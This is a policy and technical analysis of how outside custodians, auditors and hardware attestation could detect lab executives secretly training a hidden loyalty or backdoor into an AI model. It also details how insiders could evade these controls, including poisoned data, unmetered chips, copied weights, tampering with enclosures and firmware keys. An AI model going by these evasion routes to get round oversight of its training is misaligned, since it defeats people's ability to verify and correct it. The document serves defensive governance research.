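New American audit laws look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Illinois will require large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits will check whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks. The audits could therefore cover a training-integrity rule if a lab put one in its framework.

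The Illinois bill barred payments that depend on the audit's results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This helps, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

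### Collusion, willful blindness and reluctance

A provider's leaders could help a lab's leaders hide a training run in several ways. In active collusion, they know the lab has something to hide and change the evidence to help hide it, for example by deleting 42 chip-hours from a usage report.

Willful blindness means avoiding the evidence. The provider might agree to stop metering a cluster, or tell its staff not to compare the usage records with the lab's log. Nobody has to falsify anything, and the executives can later say truthfully that they didn't know about the run.

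Commercial reluctance is more ordinary. For example, an employee at the provider might notice busy machines with no matching log entry. A manager asks the lab about it, and the lab's chief executive says the project is confidential. The manager accepts this because the customer is important and there may well be an innocent reason.

Each of these needs a different response. Independent measurements can expose a false report, and a contract can prevent willful blindness by requiring the provider to meter every machine. To deal with reluctance, the provider's systems could send any discrepancy straight to the custodian, before a manager can decide that it isn't worth a quarrel.

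### When going along pays

A simple model shows what might deter a provider's leader from colluding. Suppose the leader gains G by going along and loses L if someone exposes the arrangement, which happens with probability P. A leader who cares only about the expected payoff goes along when:

G > P × L

If only one person could expose the secret and has a chance p of doing so, then P = p. With n independent witnesses, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is:

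P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, purely for illustration, that colluding is worth $500 million to the provider's leader, exposure would cost $5 billion, and each witness has a 2% chance of revealing the secret.

| Witnesses | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $100 million | Goes along |
| 5 | 9.6% | $480 million | Goes along |
| 6 | 11.4% | $571 million | Refuses |
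| 20 | 33.2% | $1.66 billion | Refuses |

In this example, the sixth witness changes the decision. But real witnesses are not independent. They often work for the same boss, have signed the same confidentiality agreement, and read the same dashboard, which a single administrator may have edited. Each may also assume that someone else will speak up.

A good cover story could keep all the witnesses silent. If there is a 50% chance that they all believe the run is a classified government project, the chance of exposure with 20 witnesses falls from 33% to about 17%, and it can't exceed 50% with any number of witnesses. Correlation between witnesses can also hurt the conspirators, since one person who speaks publicly may encourage others to confirm the account.

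The result also depends on whose gains and losses the model includes. A company might lose billions from a scandal after the executive who approved the deal has collected a bonus and left. Andersen kept Enron as a client even though the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain.

### How likely is collusion?

Active collusion would probably be rare. A provider keeps billing records, power readings and network data in different departments, so a convincing false report would need several people's help. The lab's leader would also have to trust the provider's leader, who could report the request or use it for blackmail. And the provider's leader would have little reason to help give a model a secret loyalty to somebody else, who might later turn on the provider.

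Rivals would also gain customers by exposing a conspiracy. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. But a rival usually can't see the usage records of another lab's data center, and two companies that inspect each other might both be lenient.

On the other hand, suppliers have large investments in the labs, and the heads of a few companies could collude privately. They could also gain much more than anyone stood to gain in Gujarat. Forethought argues that someone who seized power with AI could use it to stay in power indefinitely. If a secretly loyal model made that possible, the conspirators might never face the loss L, because by the time they were exposed, no one could punish them. Automation could remove witnesses at the provider, as it could at the lab.

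For now, reluctance seems a much more likely problem than a conspiracy to seize power. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports for only a few hundred dollars. A lab leader who can pass off a small run as ordinary post-training doesn't need the provider's help, so active collusion becomes worth the risk only once the provider's checks are good enough to catch the run.

### Making the checkers harder to capture

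Rotating auditors is the most familiar remedy, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were misreporting 29% of readings. A new auditor who depends on the same clients has the same reason to please them, so rotation is more useful when somebody else chooses the replacement. Frequent rotation is also harder at a complicated company, because each new auditor has to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such cases. Very few firms may be able to audit a frontier lab, so the same ones would soon be reappointed.

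A common fund would address the incentive more directly. Labs could pay into it according to how much compute they use, and the fund would choose the auditors and pay them a fixed fee. This could make the auditor independent, but it wouldn't work for the provider, because no realistic fee would outweigh what a provider earns from a lab. It therefore seems better for the provider to supply raw records and for the auditor to judge them.

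The custodian could also test the checkers. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. In a data center, the custodian could arrange for a harmless job to run without a log entry. If the provider didn't mention the gap in its next report, the custodian would know that the check wasn't working, without catching a real violation. The few people who arranged the test would have to keep it secret from the provider's leaders.

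Provider staff could have a personal duty to report. A named engineer might have to tell the custodian about any unexplained chip-hours within three days, and face a penalty for staying silent. The provider would need the custodian's consent to dismiss that engineer. A duty to report is stronger than the mere opportunity Andersen had to speak up at its private meetings with Enron's board. It also makes reporting easier to defend, since the engineer can say that the law or the contract required it.

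The Illinois law doesn't go this far. It requires large AI developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Officers and directors receive a quarterly summary, which is a problem if one of them is the suspect, but employees can also use a hotline run by the state attorney general. The requirement applies to AI developers, so it wouldn't give staff at an ordinary cloud company a similar channel.

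Sending the provider's records to two separate recipients would make a bad report harder to suppress, because an executive who had won over the auditor would also have to win over the second recipient, perhaps a regulator. The two should have different employers and funders, or one payment or threat might silence both. A second copy would not help if the provider falsified the figures before sending them, so the separate power sensor would still be necessary.

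### When the provider is the threat

A provider with enough access to police a lab may also be able to tamper with the lab's models. The provider's leaders could copy the weights, alter training data, or plant their own secret loyalty. They can override the provider's internal security controls, much as a lab's leaders can override the lab's. Chips also have to process the weights in usable form, so someone with physical access to the machines may be able to read them.

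A provider could also abuse its power to stop a job by delaying a rival's training run or gaining leverage in a price negotiation.

A lab can reduce these risks by giving the provider as little access as possible. The provider can count chip-hours and cut the power without reading the weights or changing any files. Signed checkpoints would help expose an altered model, but a provider could fake a match if it controls the machine that checks the signature. The lab or custodian should therefore repeat the check on equipment the provider doesn't run.

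To prevent sabotage by delay, a freeze could require approval from both the provider and the custodian. The provider could still impose a short emergency stop on its own, which would expire unless the custodian confirmed it.

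## Attested training runs on confidential-computing chips

A lab and its cloud provider can falsify a training record together because their own staff produce it. Confidential computing, which runs programs inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), would let the hardware produce and sign part of the record instead. By late 2026, companies had trained models inside TEEs on servers with eight AI chips, and researchers had produced signed training certificates on a single chip. No one has publicly demonstrated either on the thousands of servers that a frontier pre-training run needs.

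### From a key in the chip to a certificate

Suppose a lab wants to fine-tune a model on NVIDIA chips, and an outside custodian holds the key that decrypts the starting weights. The steps below, up to the release of that key, follow NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, with the custodian added.

1. When NVIDIA makes the chip, it fuses a private signing key into the silicon. Software, firmware and the host machine can't read this key.
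2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing its hash. This covers the AI chip's firmware and also the virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment on the main processor where the training program will run.
3. The AI chip and the virtual machine set up an encrypted connection, so other software on the server can't read or alter what passes between them.
4. The custodian sends a random number, called a challenge. The machine returns a signed report containing the measurements and the challenge, which shows that nobody is reusing an old report.
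5. The custodian checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA also runs a service that does this for its chips.
6. If everything matches, the custodian sends the decryption key to the virtual machine. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted and training can't start.
7. The approved software trains the model. It hashes the code, data and starting weights as it reads them, and the new weights when it finishes. The hardware then signs a certificate listing all the hashes.

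Everything here depends on the root of trust, which is the key in step 1 and the circuitry that guards it. The main processor has its own root of trust, supplied by Intel or AMD, so the certificate relies on at least two manufacturers.

### An example with four approved hashes

The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long. Real ones often have 64.

| Name | What it identifies | Approved value |
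|---|---|---|
| E | Firmware, drivers and virtual machine | 7f3a |
| C | Training code and settings | 19d2 |
| D | Training data | 5b81 |
| W₀ | Starting weights | c04e |

The custodian sends the challenge 4471, the run goes ahead, and the new weights, W₁, have the hash 92aa. The hardware signs the whole set:

certificate = sign(4471, E = 7f3a, C = 19d2, D = 5b81, W₀ = c04e, W₁ = 92aa)

Before a server loads these weights for customers, it hashes them, gets 92aa, and looks for a certificate that lists 92aa as the output and shows approved inputs. If the lab trains the model again, the next certificate will list 92aa as the hash of the starting weights, so an auditor can trace the model back through its earlier training runs.

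If the chief executive has someone slip 250 documents into the dataset after its approval, the data hash becomes e90b, which isn't on the list. If the chief executive instead copies the finished weights and trains them further on rented chips, the resulting weights might have the hash 0d3f, and no certificate will exist for them.

Real datasets are harder to hash because they are often too big for protected memory. The training software therefore reads records from an ordinary disk, in random order, and someone could alter a record after it is checked but before it is used. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hashing each record, together with its position in the dataset, as the software reads it. It then multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.

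With a tiny prime, 101, and three records that hash to 7, 12 and 30, the calculation is:

- 7 × 12 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96
- Replacing the last record with one that hashes to 31 gives 2,604, which leaves 79

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so an honest run gets 96 however it shuffles the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find a different dataset with the same result.

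### Systems that issue training certificates

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the security startup Mithril Security released an early version of such a system, AICert, in 2024. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, in this case a virtual one supplied by Microsoft's cloud. AICert stores hashes of the startup software, the training inputs and the resulting weights in separate TPM registers, then requests a signed copy of those registers. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert also records the amount of compute that the training software reports. An auditor could compare that number with the provider's chip-hours.

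AICert was a proof of concept for fine-tuning, and *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) acknowledged that no third party had audited it. AICert also assumes that the cloud provider can be trusted, since the provider runs the machines and supplies the virtual TPM (Mithril Security, *AICert tech overview*). This is a more serious weakness if a lab colludes with its provider. Newer systems based on TEEs aim to remove the need to trust the provider by protecting the training program even from the software the provider uses to manage the server.

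Chantasantitam and colleagues built one of these from an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million weights, in about 6.7 hours. Producing the certificate added about three seconds when the dataset fitted in protected memory, and 24 minutes, or about 6%, when the software had to hash records from disk. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, producing the certificate added 0.2% to 1.4% to the time. These figures exclude any slowdown from running inside a TEE.

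The researchers also used a program that checks security protocols to confirm that a dishonest operator couldn't forge or reuse a certificate, as long as the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as designed.

In some other systems, "attestation" means something weaker. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a model's data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run times, each tied to the hash of the finished model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes an open-source training platform that automatically produces a similar inventory. These are useful formats for a training log, and they stop anyone from attaching one model's history to another. But without hardware evidence, lab leaders who control the signing software can still sign false claims.

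Other designs do not need trusted AI chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving training, keeps the model in a protected main processor and has that processor recheck random samples of the work done by ordinary AI chips. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) relies on fingerprints of the weights and occasional replays of training steps, which lengthen training by up to 19% on models of up to 2 billion weights.

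### Training on eight chips at once

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, reports that confidential computing does not yet support workloads that run across several AI chips. That claim was already out of date when the paper was published. It comes from the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues on rule-enforcing chips rather than from a new test.

By June 2026, the confidential-computing company Tinfoil had spent a year measuring such work with its partners (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). One partner, Workshop Labs, was post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, an open model with about a trillion weights, on several NVIDIA Hopper chips because a model that size doesn't fit on one.

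NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, officially supports confidential computing on up to eight chips in a server and encrypts the fast NVLink links between them. Hopper leaves those links unencrypted and relies on isolating the group of chips from everything else.

Two companies that sell confidential computing published training measurements in the summer of 2026. Verma and Drean tested Hopper and Blackwell servers for Tinfoil. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid tested a Blackwell server for Confidential.ai. Some runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing needs by training only a small set of added weights.

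| Test | Model | Chips | Training | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 43 billion weights, partly active | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | Full | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | Full, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | Full, 8-bit | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Full | 22% |
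| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 8 H200 (Hopper) | LoRA | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | Full | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | LoRA | 42% |

Verma and Drean report speed losses of 18% to 32%. These percentages understate the extra time a lab would pay for, because a run at 67.7% of normal speed takes 1 ÷ 0.677 = 1.48 times as long.

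In both tests, the chips calculated about as fast as usual but lost time communicating. Asad and Grunseid attribute the training overhead entirely to encrypted traffic between chips, but that can't be the full explanation, because Verma and Drean measured an added delay of 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on Hopper, whose links aren't encrypted, and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's firmware. LoRA slows down the most because it does less calculation per step, so such delays take up a larger share of its time.

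NVIDIA reports a much smaller slowdown of 1.0% to 7.5%, but its figures are for running a finished model. NVIDIA also advertises that customers can move their work into a TEE without changing any code. The unchanged code will run, but Verma and Drean found that software often needs adapting to run fast.

Even the worst overhead hardly matters for a small run. The 42-chip-hour example would take about 62 chip-hours and cost $185 instead of $125. In the 86.4-million-chip-hour example, a 13% overhead would add 11.2 million chip-hours, or about $34 million at $3 an hour. An executive who wanted to turn the protection off could cite that cost as a reason.

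None of these multi-chip tests included training certificates. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues think their certificates could extend to training on many machines, with each machine certifying its share of the data, but they leave open how to verify the combined result if some machines are compromised.

### From one server to a data center

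Asad and Grunseid did not test training across servers either, which they say would be harder. Network cards normally move data directly into and out of an AI chip's memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through each server's main processor over an encrypted path. In their tests, that path carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each chip. AI servers commonly give each chip a 400-gigabit network connection, or 50 gigabytes per second, so this route could cut the available speed to around a fifth. A new standard called TDISP would let network cards and AI chips join the protected environment directly, but the system they tested did not support it yet.

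NVIDIA's Rubin generation makes the protected group much larger. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts the connections between all of its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. The rack entered production around June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the whole rack runs at close to its unencrypted speed, but there do not seem to be any public measurements of a training run on it. A run on 40,000 chips would still need more than 550 racks, and much of its traffic would go between them.

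*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates attestation on AI chips, at the standard governments would need, as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but lacking a working prototype. This still seems right for frontier pre-training. It is too pessimistic about fine-tuning on a single chip, because Chantasantitam and colleagues have a prototype for that, although it doesn't defend against someone who tampers with the hardware.

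A small run to plant a secret loyalty nearly fits on one protected server. Training all of a model's weights typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for the earlier model with 100 billion weights. Eight B200s have roughly 1.46 terabytes. A lab could fit the run on one server by using B300s, which have more memory, or LoRA, which needs far less.

But a rule requiring attestation only for small jobs would be easy to evade, since an executive could add the data to a large job. The rule would have to cover all post-training, including reinforcement learning that runs on many servers at once. During reinforcement learning, the model often uses tools and simulated tasks that run outside the TEE, and the approved software would have to record their outputs too.

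### Google's and Amazon's chips

The evidence so far covers only NVIDIA's chips, but labs also train on other companies' chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports from an industry workshop that Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing as of October 2025, though Google may have added it since. It is also unclear whether Amazon's Trainium chips can attest a training run.

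Anthropic's software moves jobs among TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA chips. If some of those chips can't attest, an executive could avoid a certificate by running the job on them. To close that gap, Anthropic would have to train its main models only on chips that can attest, and would lose some of the flexibility it built the software to provide.

### Who holds the root key

When a lab trains on NVIDIA's chips, its executives can't sign a false report themselves, because NVIDIA installed the signing keys. NVIDIA also publishes the approved firmware values and runs the main verification service, so a custodian has to trust NVIDIA not to approve altered firmware for an important customer. NVIDIA has a strong reason to refuse, because banks, hospitals and governments would have little use for its confidential computing if they learned that it had approved altered firmware even once.

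Google designs its own chips, so it would presumably control their keys and approved firmware if it added attestation. Google would then hold the root of trust. It is an outside company to Anthropic but the parent company of Google DeepMind, so a signed report about a DeepMind run would be hard to distinguish from Google's own assurance. Any other lab that switches to chips of its own design will have the same problem.

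An independent firm could install the keys at the factory, or several parties could share custody of the master key used to certify them. Either step would help, but neither would rule out a hidden flaw in the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem between rival countries, which may not trust each other's chip suppliers. It suggests publishing the designs of the security circuits for open review and scanning finished chips to check that they match. Both measures still need research, and replacing the insecure chips already in data centers would take longer.

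Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current TEEs, so attestation offers the least assurance in a data center that the lab runs itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. An outside operator at the site, or tamper-evident seals that a custodian inspects, would make it harder for the lab's leaders to secretly arrange physical access.

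### Who approves the code

A signed measurement is useful only if somebody has set an expected value to compare it with. NVIDIA and Intel can supply expected values for their own firmware, but they can't know which training code or dataset a lab has authorized. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that a "trusted authority" provides such values, but don't say who that would be at a lab.

If the chief executive can add a hash to the list, attestation only confirms that the machines are running what the chief executive chose. The custodian should therefore keep the list and require, for example, two authorized employees to sign each change. The chief executive could still pressure both employees, but the custodian would have their names and a permanent copy of the change.

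The larger difficulty is the number of code versions. Researchers at a lab edit training code all day, and changing even a comment produces a new hash. A custodian who had to approve every version would either delay the lab's work or start approving everything without reviewing it.

A more practical approach might be to approve only a small recording program. The virtual machine would contain this recorder, which would accept any code and data but hash them and send the hashes to the custodian before starting the job. In the example above, the custodian would require E = 7f3a, and that value would change only when the recorder or firmware did. C and D could be anything, as long as the recorder reported them. This wouldn't prevent a forbidden run, but an executive couldn't carry one out unrecorded without changing E.

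The recorder would have to keep working after the job starts. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check at startup, and a program that passes it can still download new instructions or let an engineer log in later. The recorder would need to block or log all such downloads and logins. A bug in the recorder might let someone change its behavior without changing the measured value.

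Developers can also write code whose purpose is hard to understand. Baker and colleagues note, as an open problem, that even with trustworthy system software, a verifier may struggle to establish what the training code does and where it keeps the model and data.

### True certificates for bad data

Like any signed training history, a certificate can be accurate even if the model was trained on poisoned data. Mithril Security warns that AICert certifies only that certain code ran on certain data, and that someone has to check the code and data separately. Aguirre and Millet overstate what attestation can show when they write that a verifier could attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". They concede later in their article that the project hasn't addressed poisoned data.

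Certificates for earlier steps can at least show where the data came from. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can certify that a particular filtering program produced one dataset from another. An auditor could use these certificates to find the step at which the 250 documents first appeared. Certifying a filtering step adds proportionally more time than certifying training does, about 60% in a test where the software hashed records from disk, but a lab only has to do it once for each version of a dataset.

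The system can also certify which model wrote an answer. In tests of longer conversations, this added 4% to 13% to the running time. Much post-training data comes from other models, so these certificates would help an auditor check whether any of it came from a model with an unexplained history. Someone would still have to read the data, or test the model trained on it, to find out whether anything is wrong.

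### Machines that send no report

Attestation also provides no evidence about a machine that never takes part. Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to check the work that a developer declares and, as a separate task, make sure that there is no undeclared work. A lab could produce perfect certificates for its official runs while an executive trains another version of the model on 32 chips in ordinary mode. Today's chips will run that job, though some designers want future ones to block unapproved work.

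The keys inside the chips could help a custodian find such gaps. Each chip's key is unique, so the manufacturer could give the custodian a list of every chip it delivered to the lab's data centers. The custodian could then expect a signed report from each chip, even an idle one, every few minutes. If 32 chips stopped reporting for 80 minutes, the custodian could ask why and compare the answer with the power readings. A failed network cable would at first look the same as a deliberate gap, and large clusters have many failures, so the custodian would need a quick way to rule out ordinary faults.

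This wouldn't cover chips that the executive rents elsewhere. Encryption could cover them if the lab's weights were readable only inside attested machines, because an executive who copied the file couldn't train the model without the custodian's key. However, the largest pre-training runs would probably still have to happen outside TEEs, where the weights would be readable until the lab encrypted them. An executive could keep a copy from that period and train it on any machine, even years later. The lab's protected servers would reject the resulting model because it lacked a certificate, but servers outside the system would still run it.

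## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: chips that enforce rules on their owner

An attested chip can prove what it ran, but its owner can still turn attestation off and run something else. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a 2025 proposal commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, would prevent this with AI chips that block forbidden jobs even when their owner orders them.

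Petrie and colleagues designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees mainly for treaties between rival states that can't agree on an inspector. A lab that runs its own data centers presents a similar problem, because everyone on site who could refuse the chief executive's order works for the chief executive.

### A sealed box and a second processor

Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor" that checks its work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favor placing this processor on the data path into and out of the AI chip, where it can inspect, encrypt or block the traffic. The AI chip's design could then stay secret. The guarantee processor would be simple and open-source so that outsiders could check it.

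The enclosure stops the owner from wiring around the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows signs of a break-in, is enough if the aim is to check afterward what a lab did. Preventing a forbidden job requires an enclosure that reacts to a break-in immediately. For example, drilling through a fine conductive mesh in its walls could trigger a circuit that wipes the chip's keys or destroys the chip with a voltage surge.

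Companies already sell such enclosures for small cryptographic processors. An AI chip is harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also think state-backed attackers could probably break the best current enclosures.

### One job, from request to refusal

Take the earlier example of a small post-training run on 32 chips for 80 minutes, and suppose that an outside custodian must approve every job. Petrie and Aarne's components could work together like this:

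1. An engineer declares the job, listing the 32 chips and the hashes of the starting weights, code and data.
2. The guarantee processors send the custodian a request to connect those chips. If the job has the required approvals, the custodian returns a signed permit and the chips' public keys.
3. Each guarantee processor checks the permit and exchanges encryption keys with the other 31. Machines outside the group can't read their traffic.
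4. During training, the lab's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or sending a result to another chip. Together these declarations form a compute graph, which records the earlier results that went into each new one.
5. The guarantee processors repeat a random sample of the calculations to check the declarations.
6. At the end, they sign a record of the job and encrypt the new weights so that only approved chips can read them.

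An executive without a permit couldn't get past step 2, because the chips need one another's keys to train together. If the executive got a permit for one job and ran another, the guarantee processors could cut off the data when the declarations or calculations didn't match.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Suppose it can therefore check each operation with a probability of 1/192. Someone who falsified ten operations would probably escape, but someone who falsified 1,000 almost certainly wouldn't:

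- Ten false operations: (191/192)¹⁰ ≈ 95% chance of escaping
- 1,000 false operations: (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5% chance of escaping

Petrie and Aarne's rough figure is ten declarations per chip per second. At that rate, the 80-minute job would produce about 1.5 million declarations, or 1.5 gigabytes. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, too much for each guarantee processor to keep a full copy, so the processors would have to share the work of checking the declarations.

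Petrie and Aarne say that checking compute graphs while a job runs still needs significant research. A custodian who trusts the AI chip to follow its instructions could use a simpler version, in which the guarantee processor only records the code and data that go in.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Limiting the compute behind a model requires combining the chips' counts, since each chip can measure only its own share of the work. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor keeps a list with a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data, and attaches this list to everything it sends. A processor that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. The counts are kept separate because passing along a single running total would count some work twice.

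| Event | Chip A's list | Chip B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and got 5,000. A list covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

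A lab could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processors would therefore hash all outside data, and an auditor would have to explain it. Alternatively, the processors could accept only data whose hash was registered months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, a lab would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations.

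The count would do little to expose a secret loyalty, because a small run barely changes the total. The record of outside data could be more useful. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, so anyone who loaded a copy from ordinary storage would have to explain a very large file. But the new training text might be less than a gigabyte. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation, which a custodian looking for secret loyalties couldn't allow.

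### Which training rules a chip could enforce

| Rule | What the guarantee processor would check | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below a compute limit | The combined operation counts | Looks feasible |
| Run only approved jobs | The custodian's signature | Looks feasible |
| Use only approved data and starting weights | Their hashes | Looks feasible |
| Keep the weights on approved chips | Which chips hold the decryption keys | Looks feasible |
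| Test the model at set intervals | Whether the test ran, and the score | Feasible, but a lab could train the model to fool the test |
| Give the model no hidden loyalty | No known measurement | Not feasible at present |

The last rule fails because training a loyal model and training an honest one involve the same kinds of calculation. A secret loyalty is defined by who really benefits from it, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't tell who really benefits from a computation. They think chips might be able to verify that a lab trained a model to follow a particular published set of principles, but how to do this is an open problem.

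Some of the proposal's safeguards for ordinary users would also have to be removed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always allow work on clusters too small to be dangerous, since criminals can get that much computing power anyway. Depending on the limit, a cluster of 32 chips might qualify, and a lab's executives could use it to plant a loyalty in a model without asking anyone.

### Who can change the rules

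The rules will need updating, if only to fix bugs. A guarantee processor would accept new firmware (its built-in software) only if enough keyholders from a fixed list had signed it. Whoever can gather those signatures controls the chips. If a lab's executives can get them, they can delete the rule that constrains them, and since an update can also change the list of keyholders, they would need the signatures only once. Petrie and Aarne would let some changes require more signatures than others, and changing the list should presumably require the most.

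The owner could also keep the old rules by never installing an update. To prevent this, each version would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock until it received a new one. According to Petrie and colleagues, expiry is also the only reliable off switch, because an owner can block a message telling the chip to stop but can't forge permission to continue. It works slowly, though, since an executive could ignore a new rule until the old version expired.

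*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the part of the proposal about treaties, warns that expiry could let a single keyholder use everyone's chips as leverage by refusing to sign the next version. It suggests requiring every keyholder to approve new rules but only a majority to extend the current ones. Some keyholders could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for a few of their own machines. Making every chip report its version would help, but not with chips that the owner claims to have lost.

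A keyholder might also find a way around the rules and then veto the update that would fix it. Under a treaty, this could leave one country free of restrictions that still bind the others. The same risk is a good reason to deny lab executives a veto over security fixes, even if they have a say in other changes.

Petrie and colleagues' "binding commitments" seem better suited to a lab. The owner chooses rules and locks its chips into them for a fixed period, and outsiders can verify this. A lab's leaders could commit for a year and promise to renew six months before the end. If they let the renewal date pass, outsiders would have six months to find out why. The scheme still requires leaders willing to commit, and a patient executive could wait for the period to end.

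### Prototypes and the chips already installed

When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, there was a prototype that monitored a chip through detailed power measurements. They estimated that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and testing them against attackers. If the system fitted easily into existing servers, deployment could follow in two to four years. They had hoped for 2027, in time for the largest data center construction.

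A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed FlexHEG in its "requires R&D" category. It rated a rule requiring several parties to approve each training run as "speculative", its lowest rating, because no prototype existed. That rating seems a little harsh for a single lab, since some of the open questions the paper lists, such as how to choose the signatories, are much harder for governments. Phones already check signatures before installing updates, but it is still unproven whether the check can withstand an owner who has the chip and plenty of time.

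Chips already in use are a longer-lasting problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Even that is too optimistic for small runs. A chip that is too slow for frontier pre-training can still do 42 hours of post-training, so an executive with a readable copy of the weights could use discarded H100s for many years.

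A lab could cover some existing machines sooner by replacing their network cards with ones that contain a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most promising route for a team without a chipmaker's help. The card could monitor traffic between servers, but chips inside one server communicate over their own links, so it might have little to inspect when a run stays within a single eight-chip server. The card could also read the chips' memory directly, except when the chips are in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode.

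### Cost, break-ins and abuse

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that labs might accept 1% to 2% in extra costs, or 5% if regulations required it. Encryption alone could use up much of that. They estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, although special circuits could do it more efficiently. Repairs are another expense, because technicians can't open a sealed box without weakening the guarantee. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside.

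The guarantee processor also gives attackers a new target, and a flaw in it could affect every chip at once. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the design simple and public, and possibly using three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an alternative that spreads thousands of tiny off switches across the chip, each of which disables some essential circuitry when its license runs out. By its figures, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

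Physical break-ins are more worrying because training a secret loyalty into a model may need only 32 chips, and a single rack-sized enclosure could hold more than that. Petrie and Aarne argue that nobody could secretly tamper with a large number of chips, which is reassuring about giant training runs but may not rule out a small one. Smaller enclosures would limit the damage from each break-in but would take longer to design.

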